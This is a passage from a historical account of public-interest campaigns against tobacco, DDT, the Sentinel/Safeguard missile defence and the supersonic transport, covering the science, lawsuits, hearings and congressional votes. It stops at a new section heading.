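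In the United States, four health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, wrote to President Kennedy in 1961 to ask for a commission on smoking. His Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, then appointed a committee of ten scientists. He let the tobacco industry, among others, strike names from the list of candidates, and excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the subject. Several of the members smoked. The companies therefore had little ground to object to the committee when it announced in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

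The committee had far more evidence than Doll and Hill had in 1950. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a study of how the committee reasoned, gives a combined odds ratio of 5.4 from 25 case-control studies. It also reports that in seven cohort studies, the death rate from lung cancer was nearly eleven times as high among smokers as among nonsmokers. Two studies by the American Tobacco Company had found no extra deaths among its workers, who smoked heavily. The committee's independent scientists rejected these studies because they compared people fit enough to hold a job with the whole population, which includes the sick. The company's studies also lacked records of how much each worker smoked.

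The official finding gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, grounds to act. Within days it proposed requiring strong warnings on packs and in advertisements. The industry appealed to Congress, where members from tobacco-growing states held powerful positions, and Congress passed a weaker law. From 1966 each pack carried the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law also barred the FTC for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements, and barred states from requiring their own. The label also benefited the companies, because they could tell juries that smokers had known the risk.

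### Free air time and the broadcasting ban

John Banzhaf, a 26-year-old lawyer, used the Surgeon General's report to get anti-smoking messages on the air. In December 1966 he wrote to a New York television station to ask for free time to reply to its cigarette commercials. A rule called the fairness doctrine required broadcasters that aired one side of a controversial public issue to air the other. When the station refused, he complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed broadcasters. In June 1967 the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to give a significant amount of time to the case against smoking, and the courts upheld the ruling.

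Banzhaf relied on a legal right, and it worked because stations needed the FCC to renew their licences. He could use it only because the government had already declared cigarettes dangerous. For about three years, stations ran health charities' anti-smoking messages alongside the industry's commercials. Cigarette consumption per adult fell every year from 1967 to 1970.

The companies found the anti-smoking messages so damaging that in 1969 they offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law for acting together. Congress instead banned cigarette commercials on the air from January 1971. The ban, apparently the health groups' biggest victory of the period, also ended the stations' obligation to broadcast replies, and most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared. The companies moved their money to magazines, billboards and sponsorship, and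 consumption per adult rose again for the next few years. Other things changed too, so the rise does not prove that the ban backfired. Still, the companies had judged that the replies hurt them more than losing their commercials would.

### Second-hand smoke

While the argument was about smokers, the industry could answer that adults were free to take a risk. In the 1970s local groups of non-smokers began to demand smoke-free sections, arguing that they had never agreed to breathe other people's smoke. At first they had little evidence that this smoke caused serious disease. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that, among more than 91,000 non-smoking wives, those whose husbands smoked more were more likely to die of lung cancer.

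Second-hand smoke has a much smaller effect than smoking itself. Later reviews estimated that living with a smoker raises the risk of lung cancer by roughly 20 to 30%, whereas the heaviest smokers in the doctors' study had about 25 times the risk of non-smokers. A small increase is easier to blame on errors, such as former smokers telling researchers they never smoked, and the tobacco companies hired scientists to press such objections. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed second-hand smoke as a known cause of cancer. The companies sued, and in 1998 a federal judge threw out much of the agency's analysis and criticised how it had chosen and combined the studies. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2002 on the procedural ground that the EPA's report was not a regulation that anyone could challenge in court.

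By then lawmakers in many places had restricted smoking without waiting for the courts. Campaigners did best in town councils and state legislatures, where the industry's lobbyists were weaker than in Congress. Flight attendants, who could describe breathing smoke at work, helped persuade Congress to ban smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990. The idea that bystanders had a right to clean air did not depend on exact risk estimates, and some of the weaker science was probably used more than it deserved. The bans also helped many smokers cut down or quit by making it harder to smoke.

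### Leaked papers and the state lawsuits

From 1954 on, smokers and their families sued the companies hundreds of times. For forty years no company paid damages, because juries tended to blame smokers for their illnesses and few families could afford to litigate for as long as the companies could. Two things changed this in 1994.

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore before a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next month Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and a longtime anti-smoking campaigner, received a box of about 4,000 pages from an anonymous sender. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had copied them. Some had also reached Congress and the press. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer had written, "We are, then, in the business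 of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The company sued to get the papers back from the university and lost. Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in a leading medical journal in 1995, and the university put the papers on the internet.

Epidemiologists could show that cigarettes killed people, but not what the companies had known and when. Internal company papers showed this, which mattered to a court deciding whether to punish someone. Williams was a whistleblower, while Glantz was an outside critic who gave the public access to the papers and explained them.

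States also began to sue the tobacco companies. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, demanded that the companies repay what the state had spent treating smokers who could not afford medical care. Because the plaintiff was the state and not a smoker, the companies could not argue that it had chosen the risk. The state's lawyers also used epidemiology in a new way, working out from death and disease rates how much of the medical bill was due to cigarettes. Other states followed, and Minnesota's lawyers obtained more than thirty million pages of company documents through discovery.

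In November 1998 the main cigarette companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states settled separately. The companies agreed to give up billboards and cartoon characters, make their documents public, and close the research council that had grown out of the 1954 committee. To pay for the settlement they raised prices, which probably reduced smoking more than the marketing limits did. The states were free to spend the money as they liked, and most put little of it into helping people quit. The settlement was a contract and did not bring cigarettes under any regulator's control.

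### The treaty and the 2009 law

The documents also revealed how companies had tried to weaken the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, as an inquiry for the WHO reported in 2000. In May 2003 the WHO's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which commits its members to measures such as taxes, large warnings, smoke-free places and limits on advertising. More than 180 countries have joined. The United States signed but has never ratified it. The treaty came about mainly through a vote of governments, many of which had no big cigarette company to protect. Its effect is hard to measure because countries that wanted strict rules were also the most likely to adopt them.

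In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes in 1996, partly on the evidence that companies controlled nicotine to keep people smoking. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had never given it that power. Congress granted it in June 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. Health groups supported the bill, and so did Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company. Its rivals suspected that limits on advertising would protect its lead. The law lets the FDA set standards for what goes into cigarettes and how companies sell them, but bars it from banning cigarettes or requiring companies to remove all the nicotine. The agency did not propose a low limit on nicotine until January 2025.

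### Why control took so long, and how much epidemiology achieved

Cigarettes were already on sale in 1950 and needed no one's approval, whereas a company that wants to build a reactor needs a licence, which outsiders can oppose at a hearing. No agency had clear authority over cigarettes, and when Congress set up a regulator for consumer products in 1972, it left tobacco out. Epidemiologists therefore had no official proceeding in which companies had to answer them. Delay hurt utilities so badly that they built cooling towers to avoid it, but it made money for tobacco companies because each year without a rule was another year of sales.

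The harm was also hard to trace, because lung cancer appears decades after people start smoking and no single death can be tied to a particular pack. Officials, reporters and doctors smoked too. About 80% of middle-aged men smoked at the end of the war, and Doll thought the habit was so common that people found it hard to imagine it as a major cause of disease. These obstacles would have caused delay even without the industry's campaign, so it is hard to say how many of the lost years the campaign accounts for.

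The best evidence of what the research could do alone is the change in doctors' own smoking. Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, found that the male doctors in their study smoked an average of 9.1 cigarettes a day in 1951 and 3.6 in 1971. Over those twenty years their smoking fell from 88% of the average for British men of the same ages to 37%. Lung cancer became relatively less common among the doctors, while other cancers did not. Unlike most smokers, the doctors understood the evidence, saw lung cancer on their wards, and had repeatedly been asked about their own smoking.

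*Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort*, a 2005 editorial, credits the early findings with a large influence on the fall in smoking since the 1950s. That seems right if the credit includes what others did with the findings. Banzhaf's complaint and Mississippi's lawsuit both relied on the epidemiologists' work, though neither Banzhaf nor Moore had done any research on smoking. But the higher prices, bans and lawsuits that followed also reduced smoking a great deal, and nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of the information itself.

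Official surveys found that 42% of American adults smoked cigarettes in 1965 and about 11% in 2023. In Britain, the rate fell from about 45% in 1974, when the government's regular household survey first covered smoking, to about 12% in 2023. The rate among men had been much higher, at 80% in 1950 according to Kinlen (2005), *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*. In both countries, most of the decline came after 1974, by which time scientists had agreed for at least ten years that smoking causes lung cancer.

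## Pesticide critics, the DDT ban and the first environmental law groups

Pesticide makers, unlike cigarette makers, needed a federal registration to ship a product across state lines. The US Department of Agriculture granted registrations and could cancel them, so opponents of the insecticide DDT had an official decision to contest, which the epidemiologists had lacked. It took the opponents years to bring a challenge, because the department assumed that only the companies had a right to complain about its decisions.

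Chemists first made DDT in 1874, but nobody knew it killed insects until 1939. During the Second World War the United States used it against the insects that carry typhus and malaria. After 1945 American farmers, foresters and town councils adopted it because it was cheap, worked on many pests and lasted a long time. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) estimates that Americans used 1.35 billion pounds of it in thirty years, peaking at about 80 million pounds in 1959.

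### How DDT thins eggshells

DDT hardly dissolves in water but dissolves easily in fat, so animals tend to store it. A small fish keeps much of the DDT in the plankton it eats, a bigger fish keeps much of what was in the small fish, and a bird of prey at the end of the chain gets the largest dose. Biologists call this biomagnification. DDT can also last in soil for years or even decades. It drifts on the wind, evaporates, and washes into rivers on soil particles. Researchers found it in whales, far from any sprayed field.

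In 1965 scientists met in Madison, Wisconsin, to discuss why peregrine falcons were disappearing. Peregrines return to the same nests every year and their numbers are normally stable, so a decline is easy to notice. The birds were still laying, but many eggs were infertile or had thin shells. Researchers could compare these eggs with older ones in museums. *The Environmental History of DDT and "Silent Spring"*, a set of university lecture slides by Möller, gives the average shell weight (apparently for peregrines) as 3.8 grams in 1900–1946 and 3.1 grams in 1950–1967, a fall of about 18%.

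The dates fit DDT, but farmers had also started using other new chemicals after the war. An experiment at a federal wildlife laboratory in Patuxent, Maryland, helped separate their effects. Scientists fed kestrels, which are small falcons, a diet containing DDE, the substance DDT breaks down into. The more DDE the birds ate, the lighter their eggshells were. But DDE does not harm every species this way, so defenders of DDT could usually point to some bird that was thriving.

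### What *Silent Spring* achieved

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and popular nature writer, published *Silent Spring* in 1962, before scientists had worked out DDT's effect on eggshells. She described how careless pesticide use was harming wildlife and argued for less harmful ways to control insects. The book quickly became a best-seller.

The pesticide industry began to fight Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* before it was published. The Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* recounts that one manufacturer, Velsicol, threatened Carson's publisher with a libel suit, and that the industry's trade association spent $25,000 on public relations. Monsanto published a parody about a world starving without pesticides. Two chemists at American Cyanamid cited the Audubon Society's annual Christmas bird count to claim that bird numbers had risen since DDT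 arrived, and that robins were up by nearly 1,200%. Newspapers and farm newsletters spread the claim widely. When it finally appeared in a scientific journal in 1964, other scientists quickly refuted it.

Carson had some support inside the government. In *Environmental Controversies, News Media, and the State*, the sociologist Valerie Gunter (1994) studied *New York Times* coverage of pesticides from mid-1962 to 1964 and found that the statements and actions of federal agencies and officials largely reinforced Carson's concerns. Disagreement among the agencies helps explain this. The Department of Agriculture promoted pesticides and had a near monopoly over pesticide policy, which the Interior Department and the Food and Drug Administration were trying to reduce.

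In May 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers recommended an orderly phase-out of DDT, and three more official committees had agreed by the end of 1969. In 1964 Congress closed a loophole that had let companies keep a product registered "under protest" after the Department of Agriculture objected to it.

*Silent Spring* did not get DDT banned. American use of DDT was already falling when the book appeared, and the EPA attributes the decline to insect resistance and better products as well as to public concern and government restrictions. The Department of Agriculture did not start cancelling DDT registrations until November 1967, and it began with minor uses such as killing house flies. In *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, Primack and von Hippel write that the danger to people was never clear to the general public, and that opposition to DDT came largely from "birdwatchers" and scientists.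 This group was too small to defeat the Department of Agriculture and its allies in Congress.

### Long Island, Michigan and Wisconsin

The campaign moved to the courts on Long Island, New York, where Suffolk County sprayed DDT on its marshes to kill mosquitoes. In 1966 a local lawyer, Victor Yannacone, sued to stop the spraying, with help from a few scientists who knew the local wildlife, including Charles Wurster, a biologist at the state university in Stony Brook. The court eventually declined to rule, but by then the county had stopped using DDT.

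In 1967 Yannacone and the scientists founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) to do the same thing elsewhere. They went next to western Michigan. As before, the courts refused to take the case, but local officials who had read the evidence gave up DDT anyway. Primack and von Hippel think local disputes suited a small group, since a few scientists with a good case could get thorough local news coverage and meet the mayors and councillors who made the decisions. A town also had little at stake, because it could spray something else or not spray at all.

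In Wisconsin the EDF found a better forum than a court. Citizens there could ask a state agency to rule formally on a question, and a conservation group asked whether DDT was polluting the state's waters. The hearing opened in Madison in December 1968 and ran, with breaks, into May 1969. Scientists testified at length, and the EDF's lawyer cross-examined the industry's witnesses. Möller says that the industry defended DDT badly and that reporters carried the scientific case to the whole country. In 1970 the examiner who presided ruled that DDT was a pollutant. By 1975 Wisconsin was one of eight states that allowed DDT only in emergencies.

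About half a dozen scientists organised the EDF's entire campaign, but more than a hundred expert witnesses testified in support. Most of them would never have run a campaign themselves, but at a hearing they only had to explain their own research under oath.

### The right to sue

Late in 1969 the EDF and four other groups petitioned the Department of Agriculture to both cancel and suspend the registration of DDT for every use. If the department canceled a pesticide's registration, the company could ask for a scientific committee, a hearing or both, and keep selling until they were over, which could easily take more than a year. If the department thought the product was an "imminent hazard", it could also suspend the registration at once.

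The department cancelled four uses, invited comments on the rest, and did not respond to the request for suspension. The groups went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The EDF was not sure it would win, so in February 1970 it also wrote to scientists asking them to comment, to make sure the department heard from people other than manufacturers (Environmental Defense Fund, 1970).

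The department argued in court that the groups had no standing to sue because only companies that held or had applied for registrations could challenge its decisions. The court disagreed in *Environmental Defense Fund, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1970). The pesticide law let anyone "adversely affected" by an order appeal, and Congress had rejected an amendment that would have limited that right to the companies. The judges compared the public to customers of a regulated business, whom courts already allowed to sue. They reasoned that everyone "consumed" traces of DDT, "however unwillingly", and that an organisation with an established interest in the problem could sue on the public's behalf.

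The department also argued that it had not yet refused anything, so the court had nothing to review. The judges accepted that agencies are often slow for good reasons. But the petitioners claimed that the delay was doing permanent harm, and in that case, failing to act had the same effect as refusing. The court sent the matter back and told the department to provide a proper record of its reasons.

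This ruling mattered well beyond DDT because an agency could no longer avoid a lawsuit simply by doing nothing. In April 1972, however, the U.S. Supreme Court limited who could sue, in a case that the Sierra Club, a large conservation group, had brought against a resort planned for Mineral King, a valley in California. The court held that a group must show injury to itself or its members, and that the Sierra Club had not done so. A review by the Environmental Law Reporter (1972) concluded that groups would need to make only minor changes to their complaints, such as naming a few members who used the valley.

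Wider standing also helped DDT's defenders. When the EPA later held a hearing on DDT, it let a company that packed sweet peppers appeal against the ban, even though the company held no registration for the chemical. The company could not get peppers locally unless its growers used DDT. The EPA reasoned that if "public interest" groups could sue over DDT, so could the people who relied on it.

### How the courts forced a decision

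The case came back to the appeals court after the department had given its reasons. In December 1970, before the judges ruled, the government moved pesticide regulation to the new EPA. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (January 1971), the court noted that the Department of Agriculture had itself found "substantial questions" about the safety of DDT. The judges said Congress meant any such question to trigger cancellation notices and shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. They ordered the EPA to issue the notices, which it did eight days later. They also told it to explain more fully why it would not suspend DDT in the meantime. The EPA considered suspension twice and refused both times, so companies could keep selling DDT during the hearing.

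The judges never decided whether DDT was dangerous, a question they were not qualified to settle. They asked whether the agency had followed its own law and considered the evidence, and when it had not, they told it to try again. An agency that favoured a policy could reconsider and reach the same conclusion, but Primack and von Hippel observed that a ruling of this kind badly damaged an agency's reputation and encouraged hesitant state governments to make up their own minds. Each round also put more of the scientists' evidence on the public record.

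### The hearing and the ban

The federal hearing ran from August 1971 to March 1972, with 125 expert witnesses and 9,312 pages of transcript. Nearly all of the thirty-seven parties opposed cancellation. The EPA's pesticide staff, the EDF and three other environmental groups argued for it against dozens of companies and the Department of Agriculture, which took part both as an interested agency and as the holder of some DDT registrations. If the government had not created the EPA, the department would have been judging a case in which it opposed cancellation.

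On 25 April 1972 the examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended keeping all the "essential" uses of DDT. He accepted that DDT moved up the food chain and could harm useful animals, but concluded that it did not cause cancer in people and that the uses in dispute did not harm wildlife. He thought a few animal experiments were poor grounds for a ban, given how much DDT had done for public health.

The final decision belonged to the head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus. On 14 June 1972 he overruled Sweeney and banned nearly all remaining uses of DDT on crops from the end of the year. He explained why he thought he could do so in his opinion, *Consolidated DDT Hearings* (1972). Sweeney's findings might have carried more weight if he had said he found some witnesses more believable than others, but he had not. He had also labelled findings of fact, such as whether DDT harmed wildlife, as conclusions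 of law.

Ruckelshaus weighed the risks of DDT against its benefits, as the courts had read the pesticide law to require. The evidence that DDT harmed wildlife was strong. Laboratory and field findings on eggshells agreed, and the EDF's witnesses on the subject included professors from Wisconsin and Cornell and an ecologist from the University of California. The chief witness against them was a graduate student with limited training in statistics. The industry objected that birds in the wild were exposed to many pollutants, so nobody could prove DDT was to blame. Ruckelshaus replied that if regulators had to isolate each chemical's effect in nature, they could hardly ever judge any chemical.

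The evidence on cancer was weaker. DDT had caused tumours in mice at high doses, and most of the cancer researchers who testified thought it should be considered a potential cause of cancer in people. The Surgeon General testified that he had no information on which to indict DDT. Studies of exposed people helped little because cancer takes so long to develop and almost everyone carried some DDT. Ruckelshaus called the possibility of cancer remote and impossible to quantify, but still a reason to demand a clear benefit from using DDT.

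He found little benefit in continuing to use DDT, because other insecticides worked. About 86% of the DDT that Americans still used went on cotton, yet farmers treated only 38% of the cotton acreage with it, and cotton was still profitable in Arkansas and Texas, where DDT use had declined. If there had been no substitute, the same evidence of risk might not have been enough to justify a ban.

Both sides appealed, the industry to overturn the ban and the EDF to extend it to the few uses Ruckelshaus had spared. One of the companies argued that the EPA should have written an environmental impact statement on the ban. The judges noted that nobody had mentioned this until the case reached them, and they suspected a delaying tactic. In December 1973 they upheld the ban in full because the record contained substantial evidence for it. Under that test, judges consider whether an agency could reasonably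 have decided as it did, so the test would probably have protected a decision to keep DDT almost as well.

The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) called the victory over DDT real but the litigation "perhaps an ideal case study of the frustrations" of opposing a powerful industry. By 1971, American use of DDT had fallen from a peak of nearly 80 million pounds a year to about 13 million. The ban therefore ended only about a sixth of peak use, but it also prevented a return to DDT if other products became more expensive.

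### What the ban left untouched

The pesticide law did not cover exports. American companies shipped about 70 million pounds of DDT abroad in 1970, several times what Americans used, and much of it went to fight malaria. Ruckelshaus wrote that the EPA would not presume to judge other countries' needs. His order also let health officials keep using DDT in the United States and gave growers of onions, green peppers and sweet potatoes a chance to show they had no alternative.

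The main replacement for DDT on cotton was methyl parathion, which breaks down faster and does not build up in the food chain but is far more poisonous to the people who handle it. Four people had died when tobacco growers first used it, and one witness attributed nearly half of reported pesticide poisonings to its chemical family, the organophosphates. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban for six months so that officials could train farmers to use methyl parathion safely. Even so, the ban moved some of the risk from birds to farm workers, and no farm workers' group was a party to the hearing.

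A 1972 law allowed the EPA to make emergency exceptions, and in April 1973 the agency let farmers in Washington and Idaho use DDT against the pea leaf weevil. The Environmental Law Reporter (1973) warned that informal decisions like this could gradually bring DDT back. In 1974 the EPA let the Forest Service spray it against a moth that was attacking fir trees in the Northwest. But in 1975 the agency refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton, saying that the state had no substantial new evidence. The exceptions stayed small, at least in these first years.

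Each pesticide also needed its own case. The EDF had gone to court over two related insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin, before the DDT ban was in place. The EPA did not suspend their production until 1974. A judge upheld the suspension that September, but *Aldrin/Dieldrin Suspension Upheld* (1974) described the final outcome as far from certain.

### Other law groups

Lawyers soon built organisations around the same method. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which later put seismometers beside the Soviet test site, began in 1970 as a group of lawyers. The Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund followed in 1971. Its first director, James Moorman, had helped represent the EDF and its allies in the 1970 case on standing. Foundation grants paid for much of this work.

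By 1974 the EDF had more than a hundred legal actions under way. Most had local aims, such as saving a river, stopping a factory's pollution or changing how a state set electricity prices, but its trustees tried to pick cases that would set precedents elsewhere. A new law required federal agencies to write environmental impact statements, which gave the groups grounds to sue over projects that had nothing to do with pesticides. They still needed a government decision to challenge and a statute that set out what officials had to consider.

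## Scientists against missile defence and the supersonic airliner, 1967 to 1971

The Environmental Defense Fund beat DDT in court by showing that an agency had not followed its own statute. Scientists who opposed the government's missile defence and supersonic airliner programmes had no such statute to rely on. But both programmes needed money from Congress almost every year, so each budget gave their critics another chance to stop them.

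### The Sentinel plan

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, announced Sentinel, an antiballistic missile (ABM) system with about fifteen bases. China had tested its first nuclear device in 1964 but had no long-range missiles. McNamara presented Sentinel as a "thin" defence against the missiles China might soon build, and against a Soviet missile launched by accident.

A long-range missile would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. According to Time's *The ABM*, Sentinel's main radar had a range of about 1,500 miles and would detect an incoming missile ten to fifteen minutes after launch. If the president agreed, the Army would fire a Spartan, an interceptor with a range of some 400 miles and a warhead of about two megatons, more than a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It would explode in space, where there is no air to absorb X-rays,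 so its X-rays could disable distant warheads. A few bases could therefore cover the whole country. Smaller, faster missiles called Sprints would target any warheads that got through.

McNamara had little faith in the plan. In his speech he admitted that the grounds for it were "marginal", and warned that there would be pressure to expand it into a heavy defence against the Soviet Union, which would make the Soviets build more missiles. But President Johnson expected to face an election, and four days before the speech Richard Nixon had promised to campaign on the lack of a missile defence. Time concluded that Johnson's decision had at least as much to do with domestic politics as with foreign threats.

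### Decoys and radar blackout

The physicist Hans Bethe had long argued against missile defence as a confidential government adviser. In 1967 he decided to prepare scientists outside the government for a public debate. In March 1968 he and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who also advised the government, set out the case against missile defence in *Scientific American*. In *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of their 1974 book, Primack and von Hippel call the article probably the most influential document in turning scientists against the planned Sentinel system.

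Bethe and Garwin argued that an attacker could defeat Sentinel cheaply. In space, a light metallic balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it, and the two can look alike on radar. An attacker could surround each warhead with balloons, dummy warheads and clouds of metal strips called chaff. The defenders would have to shoot at everything or wait until the atmosphere slowed the lighter objects. By then it would be too late to use the Spartans, and the short-range Sprints could protect only small areas.

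An attacker could also blind the radar. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from the air, and these free electrons absorb or bend radar waves, an effect called blackout. The attacker could set off one warhead early to hide those behind it, and the defenders' own interceptors might also cause blackout. The attacker could also shield its warheads against X-rays or put several on each missile.

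None of this required knowing Sentinel's secret design. Physicists already understood how objects move in a vacuum and how radio waves pass through electrically charged gas, and the Army advertised the Spartan's range. The Defense Department also let Bethe use some material that had been classified. A Seattle physicist with a security clearance attended a secret briefing and reported that he could give no details but that the critics' arguments were right.

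Physics could not settle what China would do. Supporters of Sentinel assumed that China's first missiles would be too primitive to carry good decoys. Bethe replied that the Chinese would design their missiles with the American defence in mind. Time reported that he nonetheless called the system's components "well designed" and accepted the use of Sprints to protect missile silos.

### Seattle, Chicago and Boston

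In June 1968 the Senate voted 52 to 34 against a proposal to delay Sentinel's funding (Voteview, Senate vote 469, 1968). The critics then had a better issue, because eight of the first ten sites the Pentagon had announced for survey were near big cities. A missile with a range of 400 miles did not have to be so close to a city, but some senior officials wanted to be able to expand Sentinel into a defence of cities against the Soviet Union.

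In Seattle the Army wanted to use Fort Lawton, an old base that the city had hoped to turn into a park. Newell Mack, a graduate student in biophysics, wrote to newspapers and officials in other cities to find out where their sites would be, and a local congressman put his findings in the Congressional Record. Mack's colleagues at the University of Washington briefed the mayor and citizens' groups. They argued that a base would make the city a target and expose it to an accidental nuclear explosion. By the autumn the opposition included the Audubon Society and the Junior Chamber of Commerce. In December the Army moved the site to Bainbridge Island, a fashionable suburb whose residents objected too, including a congressman who usually supported the military.

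The scientists mattered most in Chicago. In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at the Argonne National Laboratory, read in his local paper that the Army was considering missile sites in the western suburbs. He belonged to a group of Argonne scientists who had discussed arms control over lunch for years. The group spent two weeks studying the subject, then called reporters they knew, and on 15 November the story ran in Chicago under two-inch headlines. At a meeting in Westchester, where the Army was considering the town dump as a site, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people voted against it.

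The Army made several mistakes. It refused to send anyone to the Westchester meeting, saying that the sites were secret. When someone asked a colonel how far from Chicago the base could be and still be effective, he refused to answer "for security reasons", and the Argonne scientists told the press that anyone could work it out from the Spartan missile's published range. The Army then chose Libertyville, north of the city, and sent the general in charge of Sentinel to speak there. He said that an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. The scientists handed out a map of the sixty square miles that one warhead would destroy and quoted the government's own weapons handbook, according to which an accident was always possible.

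The Argonne scientists worked for an AEC-owned laboratory, but they spoke as private citizens, and several used their holidays and hundreds of dollars of their own money. A Defense Department study of newspaper editorials found that papers that had supported Sentinel began to oppose it when the Chicago protests started.

Near Boston, residents led the campaign while many of the area's politically active scientists were busy in Washington. More than 2,000 people came to an Army briefing in Reading, Massachusetts, where the speakers against the system included Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser. A former Army research official who attended wrote to the Pentagon the next morning that the audience was extremely well informed and would not accept weak answers. He thought Congress might well have to cancel Sentinel if the rest of the country reacted the same way.

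Most of the scientists worried far more about the arms race than about an accident, which they agreed was unlikely. They justified warning about one by arguing that residents should not have to bear even a small chance of a catastrophe when they got nothing in return. That argument is reasonable, but they chose it largely because it would, in the words of one of them, "wake people up".

### Safeguard and the Senate votes of 1969

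President Nixon halted Sentinel for a review and on 14 March 1969 replaced it with Safeguard. He moved the bases away from the cities and changed their main purpose to protecting America's missile silos from a Soviet surprise attack. Congress was to fund two bases at first, in Montana and North Dakota.

Many of the scientists thought they had won very little, since Congress might more readily approve a system in sparsely populated areas. They also had to change their argument, and now said that Safeguard's few large radars were easy to destroy, that nobody could realistically test such a complicated system, and that there were better ways to protect silos. Supporters stressed the growing Soviet missile force.

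On 6 August 1969 the Senate rejected, by 89 votes to 11, an amendment from Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican, that would have ended all spending on Safeguard. Other opponents then persuaded her to offer a version that allowed research on different kinds of missile defence, and the vote on it was tied at 50 to 50. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* points out that an amendment fails without a majority, so Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote was not needed, although accounts often say that he broke the tie. Voteview's roll calls for the period show how support changed.

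| Date | Proposal in the Senate | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| June 1968 | Hold up Sentinel's money for a year | 34–52 |
| August 1969 | Stop Safeguard but allow research on other systems | 50–50 |
| August 1969 | Allow research on Safeguard but not deployment | 49–51 |
| December 1969 | Remove Safeguard's money from a later bill | 36–49 |
| August 1970 | Refuse money for more sites | 47–52 |

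The critics lost all of these votes, but they still limited the programme. In 1970 the Senate Armed Services Committee, which normally backed the Pentagon, approved two more bases to defend silos but refused four meant mainly to defend against China. In 1971 it rejected an option to build one around Washington. The Army eventually completed only the base in North Dakota.

### Scientists cited for views they did not hold

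Officials strengthened the critics' case by misusing their own advisers. In his 1967 speech, McNamara named seven eminent scientists who opposed a heavy defence against the Soviet Union. He did not mention that six of them also opposed the thin defence he was announcing.

In 1969 Senator William Fulbright asked David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, which independent scientists he had consulted about Safeguard. Packard could remember only Wolfgang Panofsky, the head of a physics laboratory at Stanford. Two days later Panofsky testified that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and then explained why he thought the decision to deploy Safeguard was unwise. The Pentagon later sent a longer list, but, as Primack and von Hippel recount in *Advising or Legitimizing*, it had not consulted the President's Science Advisory Committee until three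 days after Nixon announced his decision.

The next year John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that a panel including opponents of Safeguard had found that the equipment would do the job the department wanted. He would not release the panel's report. Two members, the physicists Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote that they had reached no such conclusion, and Goldberger told the committee that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", or senseless from every direction. The Pentagon then published the report. The panel had concluded that a more cost-effective system could protect the silos, and had not agreed on whether Safeguard would work against China.

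Some respected physicists supported missile defence. Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, and Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate, testified for Safeguard. They did so mainly because they hoped it would lead to a heavy defence of cities, which Nixon had ruled out, and they did not try to rebut the technical objections.

### The sonic boom

President Kennedy had committed the government to a supersonic transport (SST) in June 1963, largely because Britain and France were developing one of their own, Concorde. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the programme, and Boeing won the contract to design the aircraft.

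Anything that flies faster than sound makes a shock wave, much like the bow wave of a boat, and people hear a bang when the wave reaches the ground. An aircraft makes the wave the whole time it is supersonic, not just when it passes the speed of sound, so the boom sweeps along a strip tens of miles wide beneath the whole route. Engineers measure the boom as overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal set limits of 1.5 psf in cruise and 2 psf during acceleration, and compared 2.5 psf to close-range thunder.

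The aircraft soon exceeded those limits. Boeing's design had wings that swung back in flight, but the machinery that moved them was too heavy. The FAA chose to make the aircraft larger so that it could still carry enough passengers to be profitable. Its planned weight rose from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and the expected boom rose to 2 psf in cruise and 3.5 psf during acceleration.

The government knew how people reacted to weaker booms. In 1964 the FAA subjected the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day, averaging 1.3 psf, for five months. At the end, 73% said they could learn to live with them. But more than 15,000 people complained, and the government paid $218,000 for broken windows and plaster, or roughly $600 for every million times a person was exposed to a boom.

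Primack and von Hippel used this rate, which also fitted tests over other cities, to estimate the damage from a full fleet. They assumed 400 aircraft, each flying 10,000 supersonic miles a day over a strip fifty miles wide with sixty people per square mile. People would hear booms about 12 billion times a day, counting each listener separately, and the damage would cost around $3 billion a year. They called the estimate very approximate, and a lower rate used by a government laboratory would cut it to about $1 billion. The estimate also assumed that all the flights would be over land, and overland flight was the point in dispute.

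### William Shurcliff's league

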